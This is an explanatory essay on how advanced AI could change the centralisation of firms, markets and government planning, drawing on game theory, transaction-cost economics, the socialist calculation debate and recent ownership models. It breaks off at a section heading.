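# How advanced AI could change centralisation, coordination and cooperation in human institutions

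## What coordination, cooperation and centralisation mean

Firms, markets and governments exist partly because very large numbers of people, most of them strangers, could not easily work together, trade or live under common rules without them. Knowledge is spread across many people (the economist Friedrich Hayek made this his case against central planning), finding a partner and agreeing terms takes time and money, and the partner may cheat. Advanced AI changes each of these conditions. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as searching, negotiating or buying on someone's behalf, can do some of the work that firms pay clerks, brokers and managers to do. Economists disagree about where this leads, and part of their disagreement is over what words mean. Some expect larger firms and stronger central authorities, while others expect smaller firms and more dealing between independent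 people.

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society". In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time* (1993), he counted laws, constitutions, norms, conventions and the means of enforcing them among these rules. Organisations, such as firms, trade unions, city councils and churches, are the players. So a company is an organisation and company law is an institution, though everyday English calls both institutions. North did not think that the rules are usually efficient, because people with the bargaining power to write formal rules tend to write them for their own benefit.

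Rules matter to an economy because dealing with other people is expensive. Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing a contract and enforcing it. North and John Wallis estimated that such activities took up 45 per cent of US national product in 1970.

### Coordination problems and cooperation problems

In a coordination problem, people want compatible actions but must find out what the others will do. The usual example is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau's remark about a hunter who leaves his post to chase a passing hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) gives it payoffs in *The Stag Hunt*. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever anyone else does. Two who hunt stag together get 4 each, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first and Ben's second.

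| Stag hunt | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Ann has no motive to cheat Ben, because if she knows that he is going for the stag, she does best to go too. But going is her better choice only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that he will, since a 75 per cent chance of 4 is worth the same as the 3 she can get for certain from the hare. If she thinks he is equally likely to choose either, she takes the hare, and so does he if he thinks the same about her.

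In a cooperation problem, each person gains by defecting, but everyone is better off if nobody defects than if everybody does. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, illustrates it with two tired men in a rowing boat, each with his own pair of oars. Both would rather reach the far shore than camp where they are, but each prefers not to row, whatever the other does.

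| Prisoner's dilemma | Ben rows | Ben sits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann rows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann sits** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a perfect forecast of what Ben will do is all Ann needs. In the boat, the forecast is useless to her because she does better by sitting whatever he does. If he rows, she gets 4 by sitting and 3 by rowing, and if he sits, she gets 2 by sitting and 1 by rowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) makes the general point that the argument for defecting requires only that each player knows his own payoffs, so facts about the other player don't change it.

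People in laboratories behave only roughly like this. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, had students play both games for ten rounds against changing partners. In some sessions, one randomly chosen player in each pair could first send a non-binding message about what they meant to do. In the stag hunt, the share of pairs whose choices matched rose from 51 per cent without messages to 84 per cent with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperative choices rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Most choices were still to defect, as the theory predicts, but in theory the messages should have had no effect in that game. Talking can therefore increase cooperation, even though it does not solve the cooperation problem.

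A message does not always solve a coordination problem. *Communication in coordination games* (1992) reports that in a game where one choice was less risky, as hunting hare is, two-way communication always led the players to the better outcome, but one-way communication did not. Players may also have a reason to mislead each other. Suppose that a hare hunter does slightly better when the other hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares. Then Ann wants Ben to believe that she will hunt stag even if she plans to hunt hare. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) reports the game theorist Robert Aumann's conjecture that, in a game of this sort, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". To solve the problem, each player needs information they have reason to believe, and a message alone may not provide it.

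Acting together gets harder as a group grows. David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot. Suppose the stag escapes unless every hunter keeps his post, and each of Ann's partners is 90 per cent reliable, independently of the others. Hunting the stag is then worth 3.6 to Ann with one partner, 3.24 with two and 2.92 with three. With three partners it is worth less than a hare, even though each partner is as reliable as before.

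Solving the boat problem requires changing the payoffs. If Ann and Ben can sign an enforceable agreement that anyone who sits pays a fine of 2, both of them will row, because sitting then brings 2 instead of 4 against a rower and 0 instead of 2 against a sitter. Such an agreement is a form of commitment, which means binding oneself in advance so that others can rely on a promise or a threat.

Repetition can have a similar effect. If there is a 60 per cent chance after each crossing that the same two people will cross again, they will make 2.5 crossings on average. Two conditional rowers, who start by rowing and then do whatever the other did last time, get 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. Someone who always sits gets 4 from the first crossing with a conditional rower and 2 for each of the remaining 1.5 crossings, or 7 in all. Two people who always sit get 5 each, and a conditional rower who meets one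 of them gets 4. The best choice is now to row conditionally with a conditional rower and to sit with someone who always sits. As Skyrms points out, the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and the question of trust remains. Information is useful again, however, because a conditional rower needs to know what the partner did last time.

### Four things that can be centralised

Centralisation means that something becomes concentrated in fewer hands, and the term is only clear if we specify what. It could be decision rights (the authority to decide how a resource is used), ownership, information, or political power (the ability to make rules for a whole population and enforce them on people who object).

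These can change independently. Imagine that a country's shoppers leave a department-store chain for an online marketplace with ten thousand independent sellers. Ownership of the stock and decisions about what to sell and at what price disperse from one company to ten thousand. Information stays concentrated, because the marketplace's operator can see every search and sale on the site, while each seller sees only its own sales. The operator also sets the terms on which anyone may do business there. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon has blocked AI agents that shop on behalf of consumers, while some other retail sites accept them. Such a ban applies to every seller on a site, including any who would have welcomed the agents' business. The move from the chain to the marketplace need not change who holds political power, since the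 same parliament makes the law for both.

Whether retail in this country has become more or less centralised depends on which of the four is meant. The same is true of big companies generally. A firm may buy up its rivals but let each branch manager run the branch, which concentrates ownership but not day-to-day decisions.

### Why firms exist and where they stop

*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) asks why people so often use managers to coordinate production if prices can coordinate it. Economists of the time described an economy in which workers move when another use of their labour starts to pay better. But within a factory, a worker moves from one department to another because somebody tells him to, not because relative prices have changed.

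Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Longer contracts are also difficult because he cannot say today exactly what he will want done next year. Employment replaces these separate contracts with a single one. The worker agrees, for a certain pay, to follow directions within limits, and the employer decides the details later.

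That raises the opposite question of why one firm does not produce everything. Coase thought that management has diminishing returns. As a firm takes on more transactions, each extra one may cost more to organise, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market. Size here means the number of transactions under one direction rather than the number of employees, so a company of ten people directing thousands of AI agents could be large in Coase's sense.

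This leaves open which transactions belong inside a firm. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) bases his answer on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses its value if its owner has to turn it to another use or another customer. Many suppliers may bid for a buyer's contract. Once the winner has built machinery that fits only this buyer's product, the two depend on each other, and either can take advantage when something happens that the contract did not cover. Economists call this hold-up. Williamson predicted that people will buy standard goods on the market and bring a transaction under common ownership as specific assets and serious disturbances build up. Researchers had published more than 800 tests of transaction cost economics by 2006, and the review he cites found the results broadly favourable to the theory.

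Williamson also argued that a big firm can't buy all the others and count on doing at least as well as they did separately. It would if it left each unit alone and stepped in only where that helped, but nobody can enforce the promises this requires. The owner keeps the accounts and can shift profit away from a unit it promised to leave alone, and the unit's manager has less reason to look after machines that now belong to someone else.

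Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a theory of ownership that he developed with Sanford Grossman and then with John Moore. It starts from incomplete contracts, which cannot cover every contingency, so someone must decide what they leave open. The right to do so is called residual control, and in this theory, owning something means having that right. In Hart's example, the owners of a power plant build it next to a coal mine. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig, and the mine's owner can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because transporting coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. If the plant's owners foresee this, they may instead build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport permanently.

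Buying the mine can remove the threat, but it gives the mine's manager less reason to come up with ideas. When she owned the business, she could try out her own ideas and keep the gains. As an employee, she needs permission, and her boss can take a share of the gains for giving it. Whether the merger makes sense depends on whose investment matters more and on whether the plant can replace her. If she alone can run the mine, perhaps because she relies on tacit knowledge that is hard to write down or pass on, she can hold up the plant as an employee just as she could as an owner.

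Hart and Williamson differ on where the waste arises. In most of Williamson's work, it comes from haggling after the parties have made a deal. In Hart's model, that later bargaining goes smoothly, and the waste arises because someone was afraid to invest before it.

An AI agent that lowers search costs may do little to prevent hold-up. The economist David Friedman argues in *Postscript to Coase* that market dealings get cheaper as the number of possible buyers and sellers rises, because anyone who holds out for too much loses the sale to a competitor. An AI agent that finds fifty suppliers where a clerk would have found three has this effect. But it does very little for a power plant already built beside the mine that supplies it, because the plant can't easily switch suppliers.

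### Why cheaper coordination has no obvious direction

Coordination costs are the costs of making the actions of many people or agents fit together. They arise both inside organisations and across markets, and an invention that lowers them will usually do so in both places. Coase lists the telephone among the changes that make firms larger, since it helps managers direct work at a distance. He adds in a footnote that most inventions also change the cost of using markets, and that the telephone will make firms smaller if it reduces that cost more than it reduces the cost of organising work inside the firm.

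Suppose that, before AI arrives, a firm needs 200 transactions. Buying each one from outside costs $10. Organising them inside the firm costs 10 cents for the first, 20 cents for the second and so on. The hundredth costs $10, the same as buying it, so the firm organises 100 itself and buys the other 100.

| What AI does | Cost of each outside transaction | Rise in cost with each inside transaction | Transactions inside | Total cost of all 200 |
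|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $10 | 10 cents | 100 | $1,505 |
| Halves both costs | $5 | 5 cents | 100 | $753 |
| Halves outside cost, cuts inside cost by a fifth | $5 | 8 cents | 62 | $846 |
| Halves inside cost, cuts outside cost by a fifth | $8 | 5 cents | 160 | $964 |

AI makes coordination much cheaper in all three cases, but the firm stays the same size in one, shrinks by more than a third in another and grows by 60 per cent in the last. The firm's size depends only on the relative fall in costs, so even good evidence that AI has made some task cheaper is not enough to predict whether firms will grow.

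The example simplifies by assuming that costs rise in a straight line. Real costs do not, and formal models of firm size use a better assumption. The balance may also differ between standard goods, where the main cost is finding and comparing sellers, and specialised goods, where it is the risk of hold-up. And a firm that organises 160 transactions instead of 100 has brought more activity under one owner, but either head office or the people on the spot could make the decisions.

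### AI agents in late 2026

AI agents can now handle a purchase from a vague request through to payment. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026) describes a shopper who asks for a light laptop with good battery life under a certain price. The agent compares shops, checks stock, delivery and return terms, and fills the basket. With ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on 13 November 2026, it can also pay, using a token in place of the card number, once the user has reviewed and confirmed the seller, the goods and the total. Few people let agents pay. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions for them. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday,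 according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. Stripe's payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier came to $40 billion. Its head of economic research called the technology three months old and said that the people who use it seem to be coming back. These figures measure how much people use agents, which is a poor guide to what agents can do. Retailers limit use as well as cautious shoppers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers are split over how far to let agents into their sites. An agent able to compare every shop may therefore be shut out of some of the largest.

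## The argument over whether computers could plan an economy

Coase's question of why one firm does not produce everything also applies to a socialist government, which could own every factory, farm and railway in a country and run them as a single enterprise. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether it could run them sensibly, and advances in computing keep reopening the argument. Most of the argument is about centralising ownership and decision rights, though everyone involved has also had to address information.

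### Mises, Lange and Lerner

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that a socialist state could not work out what its choices cost. People could still use money to trade consumer goods, such as cigars and cigarettes, because these would pass into private hands. But the state would own all the machines, coal and land, so nobody would buy or sell them and they would have no prices. A new railway, for example, would make transport cheaper but use up labour, iron and coal. Without prices, officials would have no common unit for comparing the savings with the costs, and could only guess whether the railway was worth building.

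Mises did not think hours of labour could serve as the unit of economic calculation. In his example, two products each take ten hours of work, including the work that went into the raw material, but one uses two units of the material and the other uses one. Measured in hours they are equal, although the first uses twice as much of a scarce material.

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that the government could set prices itself. As Lange later summarised his scheme, a planning board would start with any set of prices, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand.

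| | Wool | Labour | What shoppers will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One coat** | 1 kg | 3 hours | $40 |
| **One blanket** | 2 kg | 1 hour | $30 |
| **Available in all** | 100 kg | 150 hours | |

The board's first guess is $5 for a kilogram of wool and $15 for an hour of labour. A coat then costs $50 to make, so managers make none. A blanket costs $25, so they make as many as they can, and the wool runs out after 50 blankets with 100 hours of labour unused. The board raises the price of wool and lowers the price of labour. When both reach $10, a coat costs $40 and a blanket $30, and 40 coats and 30 blankets use up everything. Those goods are worth $2,500, the most that this wool and labour can produce, compared with $1,500 for the 50 blankets.

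Lerner (1937), in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics*, gave managers the simple rule of expanding output until the price equals the marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). Telling them to maximise profit would give the right result only under perfect competition, since a manager whose enterprise dominates its market can raise profits by producing less. He also disliked schemes in which officials solve every equation before anyone may decide anything, and wanted each official to have "only a manageable number of things to consider".

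### Hayek's objection and Lange's computer

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind has all the data needed to find the best use of resources. If one did, he conceded, the problem would be purely one of logic. One person knows of a half-empty steamer, another of an idle machine or a surplus stock that could cover a shortage, and much of this knowledge is out of date within days. Hayek thought that it could not reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality. He concluded that decisions must stay with the "man on the spot". That person also needs to fit his plans to everyone else's, and a price often tells him enough to do so. If a tin mine closes, people who use tin see the price rise and use less of it, without needing to know why.

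Lange's scheme already left many decisions to managers, so this was not a complete answer to him. Hayek had attacked the scheme in 1940. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the managers and stop them cheating, and thought that checking their calculations would take a huge number of controllers. Lange promised to reply that autumn but did not do so for 27 years. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, thinks the most likely reason is that Lange was moving towards a mixed economy with real markets. In 1945 Lange declined to revise his book on socialism because it was too far from what he then believed.

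Lange replied in 1967, asking "So what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before the age of electronics, and a slow one that overshoots and may never settle. He conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and he expected shops to go on selling consumer goods in the ordinary way. He most wanted computers for planning long-term investment, which he thought markets handle badly because today's prices reflect today's conditions, while a new industry can create demand that didn't exist before, as the television industry did for television sets.

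By then planners had a better method than trial and error. The Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich had developed linear programming, which finds the most valuable plan that the available resources allow. It also gives each resource a shadow price, the amount by which the value of the best plan falls if there is one unit less of that resource. Cutting the wool supply from 100 kilograms to 99 lowers the value of the best clothing plan from $2,500 to $2,490, so the shadow price of wool is $10, the same price the board found by trial and error. Mises had granted that planners might value a machine in a similar way, by working out what they would lose without it, but he denied that they could express the loss in money. They can if consumer goods have money prices, so his claim was too strong as a matter of logic.

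Shadow prices also let planners leave decisions to individual workshops. A workshop that knows only the two $10 prices can tell that a scarf needing a kilogram of wool and an hour of work is worth making if shoppers will pay more than $20. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, notes the irony that Kantorovich, whose method was meant to help companies and governments plan, is also generally credited with showing that production is most efficient when competing agents make local decisions.

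The clothing example is simplified, however. The problem is small enough to solve by hand, the planner knows every number in the table, nobody has lied about those numbers, and nobody has thought of making anything except coats and blankets. AI might help a planner manage without each of these simplifications, but it would help more with some than with others.

### Can a computer do the sums?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long a computer would take to plan an economy. For a problem with n variables and m constraints, solved to within an error of ε, the best guarantee he knew of limited the number of steps to an amount proportional to (m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε). If a problem gets a thousand times bigger, this limit becomes about 30 billion times larger. The Soviet Union had some 12 million distinct products in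 1983, and Shalizi generously supposed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second. But the plan has to list each product separately for each place, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With a thousand places there are 12 billion variables, and the computer needs about a thousand years.

Accepting a less accurate plan reduces computing time only slightly, because the time depends only on the logarithm of the error. Splitting the problem among many computers helps if each one ignores most of what the others are doing. But Shalizi observes that each computer is then much like a firm, and that the computers need something much like a market to coordinate their plans.

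The economists Allin Cottrell and Paul Cockshott are more optimistic. Their *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (1993) reassesses the debate in light of modern computing, and Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* offers a way to compute a balanced plan in a time that grows only slightly faster than the number of products. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi replied that this solves an easier problem. Cockshott's method can calculate that 40 coats and 30 blankets need 100 kilograms of wool and 150 hours of work, but it can't determine whether those are the right quantities or choose between two ways of making a coat. Shalizi is right, and making those choices takes most of the computation.

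His estimate of a thousand years is now less convincing. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method for linear programming whose running time grows roughly as the number of variables to the power 2.4. At that rate, a problem a thousand times bigger takes about 16 million times as long, so a one-second calculation would take six months. Their result is theoretical, since it relies on ways of multiplying matrices that are too slow at practical sizes, but it shows how much his estimate depends on the algorithms of its time. Fixed costs are harder to deal with. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly the same with ten passengers as with a hundred, and no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Markets don't handle fixed costs perfectly either, because these costs tend to produce monopolies, as Shalizi points out.

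Some critics go further and say that no computer could ever plan an economy. *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022) argues that socialist planning is non-computable, and *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) presents Mises's calculation problem as undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The second result is about arbitrary economies. A planner has to deal with only one economy and could accept an imperfect answer, so undecidability does not show that planning would work worse than a market. Shalizi calls the difficulty one of "complexity, not computability", and expects the range of problems that planners can handle to grow with computing power. AI and faster machines are more likely to reduce this obstacle than any of the others.

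### Can planners collect the knowledge?

Many of Hayek's examples are less convincing now that empty cargo space, idle machines and surplus stock often appear in databases, and a computer can use millions of separate records without first averaging them into statistics. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and infers that even an all-powerful language model could not deal with it. This inference is hasty, because Hayek's reason was that statistics lump unlike things together, and a language model need not do that. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have built an economic model in which AI moves decisions towards the centre by turning local knowledge into data.

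Tacit knowledge is a harder problem. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, compares it to riding a bicycle, which people do without being able to state the physics. She accuses Acemoglu of treating Hayek's problem as one of computing power, when Hayek's point was that nobody has access to other people's minds. She was answering a series of Twitter posts, and Acemoglu does say in his essay that Hayek's case is about more than computation. Her objection still applies to anyone who thinks that more processing power is enough. But a skill that people can't put into words may show in their decisions, and a system that records enough of those decisions may learn to imitate them. How much can be learned this way is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for a shipping clerk than for a surgeon.

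A simulation of planning can easily assume away Hayek's objection by giving the planner complete data at the start. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) stresses that, for Hayek, the relevant data do not start out as a complete table, and that tastes and techniques change while the system is running.

### Will people report it truthfully?

Suppose the manager of the clothing industry tells the planners that he has 130 hours of labour when he has 150. The best plan on those figures is 32 coats and 34 blankets, worth $2,300. The country loses $200 worth of clothing, and the manager keeps 20 hours spare in case something goes wrong. A faster computer would only find this worse plan sooner. Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with people who lie to planners. Incentives are also central to the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's case against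 planning by AI. The data come from people whom the plan will affect, and they will change what they reveal and do once they know how the planner uses the data.

AI can catch some lies by checking meters, payroll records and cameras, which would probably expose the 20 missing hours. It would find it much harder to establish that the factory could make a coat in two and a half hours instead of three if somebody reorganised the cutting room, because no record exists of a method that nobody has tried. The people who suspect it would work also have a strong reason to keep quiet if speaking up would lead to a higher target next year.

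Shalizi's remark is too sweeping, though. Economists have designed rules under which people do best by being honest. In a sealed auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Kiesling traces this field, mechanism design, to Leonid Hurwicz, a former student of Hayek's. In a planned economy, rules like these would have to reward the manager for revealing his spare capacity, and he would have to believe the government's promise not to use that information against him later. A more capable AI does not make such a promise more believable.

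Private firms have the same problem with their managers. Mises thought the problem was milder in firms because directors usually own shares or hope to. An owner-manager who hides spare capacity from his customers loses the sales himself.

### OGAS and Cybersyn

Governments have twice set out to build something like Lange's computer. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a network for managing the Soviet economy, later known as OGAS. It was to link a main computer centre in Moscow to as many as 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. The Politburo declined to fund the full network in 1970. The finance minister opposed it, and his ministry and the Central Statistical Administration each feared losing ground to the other. Ministries instead built many separate systems for their own enterprises, and these often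 could not exchange data. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames the network's failure on bureaucratic rivalry more than on any lack of technical skill.

Chile used Project Cybersyn on a small scale. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised many companies, and in 1971 it brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to help run them. His team connected factories to Santiago by telex, wrote software that flagged unusual changes in production figures, and built a prototype control room. The system was designed to give a factory time to fix a problem before alerting anyone above it. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out where supplies were short and which roads were open. The project ended with the military coup of September 1973.

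Chile's Cybersyn monitored factories but did not calculate what the whole economy should produce, so Mises Wire's *Allende's Central Planning Machine* overstates what it did by presenting it as Lange's idea put into practice. Neither Cybersyn nor the Soviet OGAS network is much evidence about whether computers could do the calculations needed to plan an economy. The Soviet Union never built OGAS, and Cybersyn ran too briefly and under too much political strain for a fair trial. OGAS is better evidence about how officials' interests affect such projects, because the network needed information from officials who stood to lose by sharing it.

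The Soviet collapse does not settle the argument either. In *Socialist planning after the collapse of the Soviet Union* (1993), Cottrell and Cockshott say that Soviet planning was one particular kind of planning with its own defects, and that better methods exist. No country has yet used the methods they propose to run its economy.

### Can planners discover what nobody knows yet?

Some knowledge does not exist until people trade. Kiesling gives the example of a can of grapefruit sparkling water. You probably can't say how much you would pay for one until you are at the airport, where it sells for $1.99 and there is a free drinking fountain nearby, and you might decide differently after a five-mile walk in the sun. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela base their case against what they call technosocialism on a similar point. They argue that prices come out of exchanges between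 owners, and that no computer can gather the knowledge behind those prices if the exchanges never take place.

An essay from the Cosmos Institute adds that people's expectations help shape the economy and change when a planner observes and intervenes, so there is "no fixed economy waiting to be measured". This is true, but central banks and large retailers also change what they measure, and they still manage to plan.

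The argument about exchange is more of a problem for a planner who abolishes shops than for one like Lange, who kept them. A state enterprise can put a new drink on sale and see who buys it. The more important question is who may try something that the authorities think is foolish. In a market, an inventor whom nine investors have turned down can go to a tenth, but under central ownership there may be only one office to ask, however good its forecasts are. AI can replace some trial and error with calculation by proposing new products and discarding bad ones before anyone spends money on them. It could do this for a ministry or for a thousand rival firms, so it gives no clear reason to prefer either.

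### Does planning inside firms prove the point?

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that large-scale planning already works, because companies like Walmart plan internally on the scale of a national economy. As a cautionary example, they cite the American retailer Sears, whose chief executive made its divisions compete with one another, with bad results. *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) counts the book among recent proposals that give weight to developments in information technology.

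Mises had an answer to this in 1920. He wrote that the branches of a big enterprise can keep separate accounts only because the materials and labour they use have market prices. He said the same of state-owned companies in a mainly private economy, which could copy improvements from private industry and see from market prices whether they paid. Walmart did not have to work out what a truck or an hour of a driver's time is worth, because both had market prices. Shalizi adds that a firm has profit as its goal. A whole economy can't aim at profit, because profit is a claim on goods that other people produce, and there is no one outside the economy to produce them.

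This reply is good, but it proves less than Mises thought. The clothing planners found a price for wool without any market in wool, though they needed to know what shoppers would pay for coats and to have honest figures about how to make them. So Walmart is decent evidence that one organisation can collect data and do sums on an enormous scale, but it does little to show that the organisation could find out what things are worth if every supplier and competitor belonged to it too. Nobody knows how small the outside market could become before its prices stopped being a useful guide.

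Chinese proposals have the same gap. Jack Ma, the founder of the online marketplace Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that big data would enlarge the role of planning over the following thirty years. A year later, Binbin Wang and Xiaoyan Li proposed a "plan-oriented market economy" built on the data that online platforms collect. Those data mostly record what people bought at market prices from competing sellers. A government could use them to predict shortages or steer investment, but if it used them to replace the sellers, it would end the market trading that produces the data.

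### Who decides what the plan is for?

The clothing plan is best only if a coat is worth $40 and a blanket $30. A planner who does not take such values from shoppers has to make them up, for millions of products. Shalizi doubts that voters could set these values. They could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, and the details also depend on whose wants matter more. He criticises markets almost as strongly, because in them people's wants count only as far as they have money to spend.

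Acemoglu's objection to central control would stand even if every technical problem were solved. His Project Syndicate essay cites the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain from the region as he could, so better data would not have helped the people who starved. But he thinks AI also weakens the usual case for leaving markets alone. Hayek assumed that markets keep information dispersed, but a few companies may come to supply a large share of humanity with information from the same models. Acemoglu therefore wants regulation to keep control dispersed, whereas opponents of regulation have used Hayek's work to argue against it.

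Kiesling replies that people's unique local knowledge will limit such concentration. This may be true as long as decisions depend on what only those people know, but they lose that protection if AI systems learn it from them.

McAllester considers the extreme case, an economy in which machines do all the manufacturing and management. Such an economy has no human producers to consult and no factory managers hiding spare capacity, and the knowledge that only people have is mostly knowledge of what they want. McAllester takes the economy's goal to be maximum production, weighted by the prices that humans pay, and asks whether machines pursuing that goal might become misaligned as the economy changes. The weights are a problem from the start because they depend on who has money. If nobody earns a wage, the people with money are those who own the machines and those the government chooses to pay.

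## Models of who should decide inside an organisation

A café chain can look up what milk and ovens cost, so it does not have Lange's problem of setting every price. It still has to decide whether head office or the café's manager chooses what to bake. Economists have modelled this choice in several ways, and they reach different conclusions about AI largely because they start from different reasons for leaving decisions to local people.

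### A headquarters and two cafés

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) applies Hart's theory of ownership to a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café franchise and the people who run its cafés. First, the three agree on who will own the cafés. Then each puts in effort that no contract could specify, such as a manager finding out what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, the cafés earn money and the three bargain over it. Because the effort comes before the bargaining, what each expects to get from the bargain determines how hard they try.

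Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each of the three parties, headquarters and two managers, receives its Shapley value. This is the average of what the party adds by joining the business, taken over every order in which the three could join one at a time. The managers cannot do business with each other without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters, as happens in three of the six orders, adds only what she can earn alone. In one order she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the other two she joins last.

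Two numbers describe the business. The first, λ, is the gain from joint direction, meaning how many times more a manager's effort adds when she and headquarters control both cafés than when they control only hers. The second, α, is what her effort adds in her own café when she works alone, as a fraction of what it adds when she works with headquarters.

Suppose that an hour of extra effort adds $6 when she works with headquarters and they control only her café. If α is 0.2, the same hour adds $1.20 when she works alone. As the owner of her café, she gets a sixth of the $6 and half of the $1.20, or $1.60. If headquarters owns both cafés, she has nowhere to work alone, but she and headquarters together control both cafés, so the hour adds 6λ dollars and she gets a sixth of that. (She also gets a third of what the hour adds when all three work together, but this is the same whoever owns the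 cafés.) Central ownership therefore makes her try harder if λ is more than 1.6. For any α, the comparison is

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés. Everyone in the model starts out doing too little because the others take part of the gain. So when the condition holds and all three try harder, central ownership produces more in total.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a firm that fails it might still do better with central ownership. If λ is 1.3 and α is 0.2, the managers will slacken under central ownership, but headquarters may make up for it, for example by developing a recipe that sells well in both cafés.

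Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ for any real firm, but they give reasons to expect it to be above 1. A hundred cafés need only 100 links to a centre, but 9,900 if each has to send messages directly to all the others. The centre can also punish a café for breaking an agreement by cutting it off from the whole network. AI may weaken the first reason, since software can easily maintain 9,900 links that people would struggle to manage.

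### Knowledge that cannot move

If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, as Hayek believed, the result reverses. In the model, a café is useless to anyone who lacks the local knowledge to run it. Suppose that headquarters owns both cafés but only the managers know their neighbourhoods. When the first manager works with headquarters and the second stays away, the second café is worthless. The first manager's hour then adds $6 instead of 6λ dollars, and she gets $1 for it, compared with $1.60 if she owned her café. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, since it can't run one without a manager. Local ownership is therefore better however large λ is.

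Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can make such knowledge transferable. It can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experts at work, and find patterns in sales data that no shopkeeper knew about. Once headquarters can own the knowledge as well as the café, the condition is again λ > 1 + 3α. AI then removes an obstacle to central ownership, but it does not necessarily make central ownership better, because λ and α still differ between businesses.

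The local manager may lose from central ownership even when it produces more. *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Benzell, 2018) gives the example of a wholesaler and a retailer who share revenue equally because each has information the other needs. Each works half as hard as would be best for the two of them together. If AI lets the wholesaler learn what the retailer knows, the wholesaler can hire her to do the best amount of work and pay her only enough to compensate her for her effort. If the two had shared a surplus of $6,000, the total rises to $8,000, but the wholesaler gets all of it and the retailer loses her $3,000. In the café model the parties choose the owner together, so a manager could ask for compensation before agreeing to the change, but she has little to bargain with if the tills have already recorded what she knows.

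Local knowledge also goes out of date, and the model does not cover who will renew it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show that very accurate AI advice can discourage people from learning, until the general knowledge they used to produce vanishes. Their result is about general knowledge, and a café's customers would go on producing sales data even if its manager learned nothing. But those data cover only what the café already sells, so somebody still has to suspect that the neighbourhood would buy something else.

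### A hundred cafés

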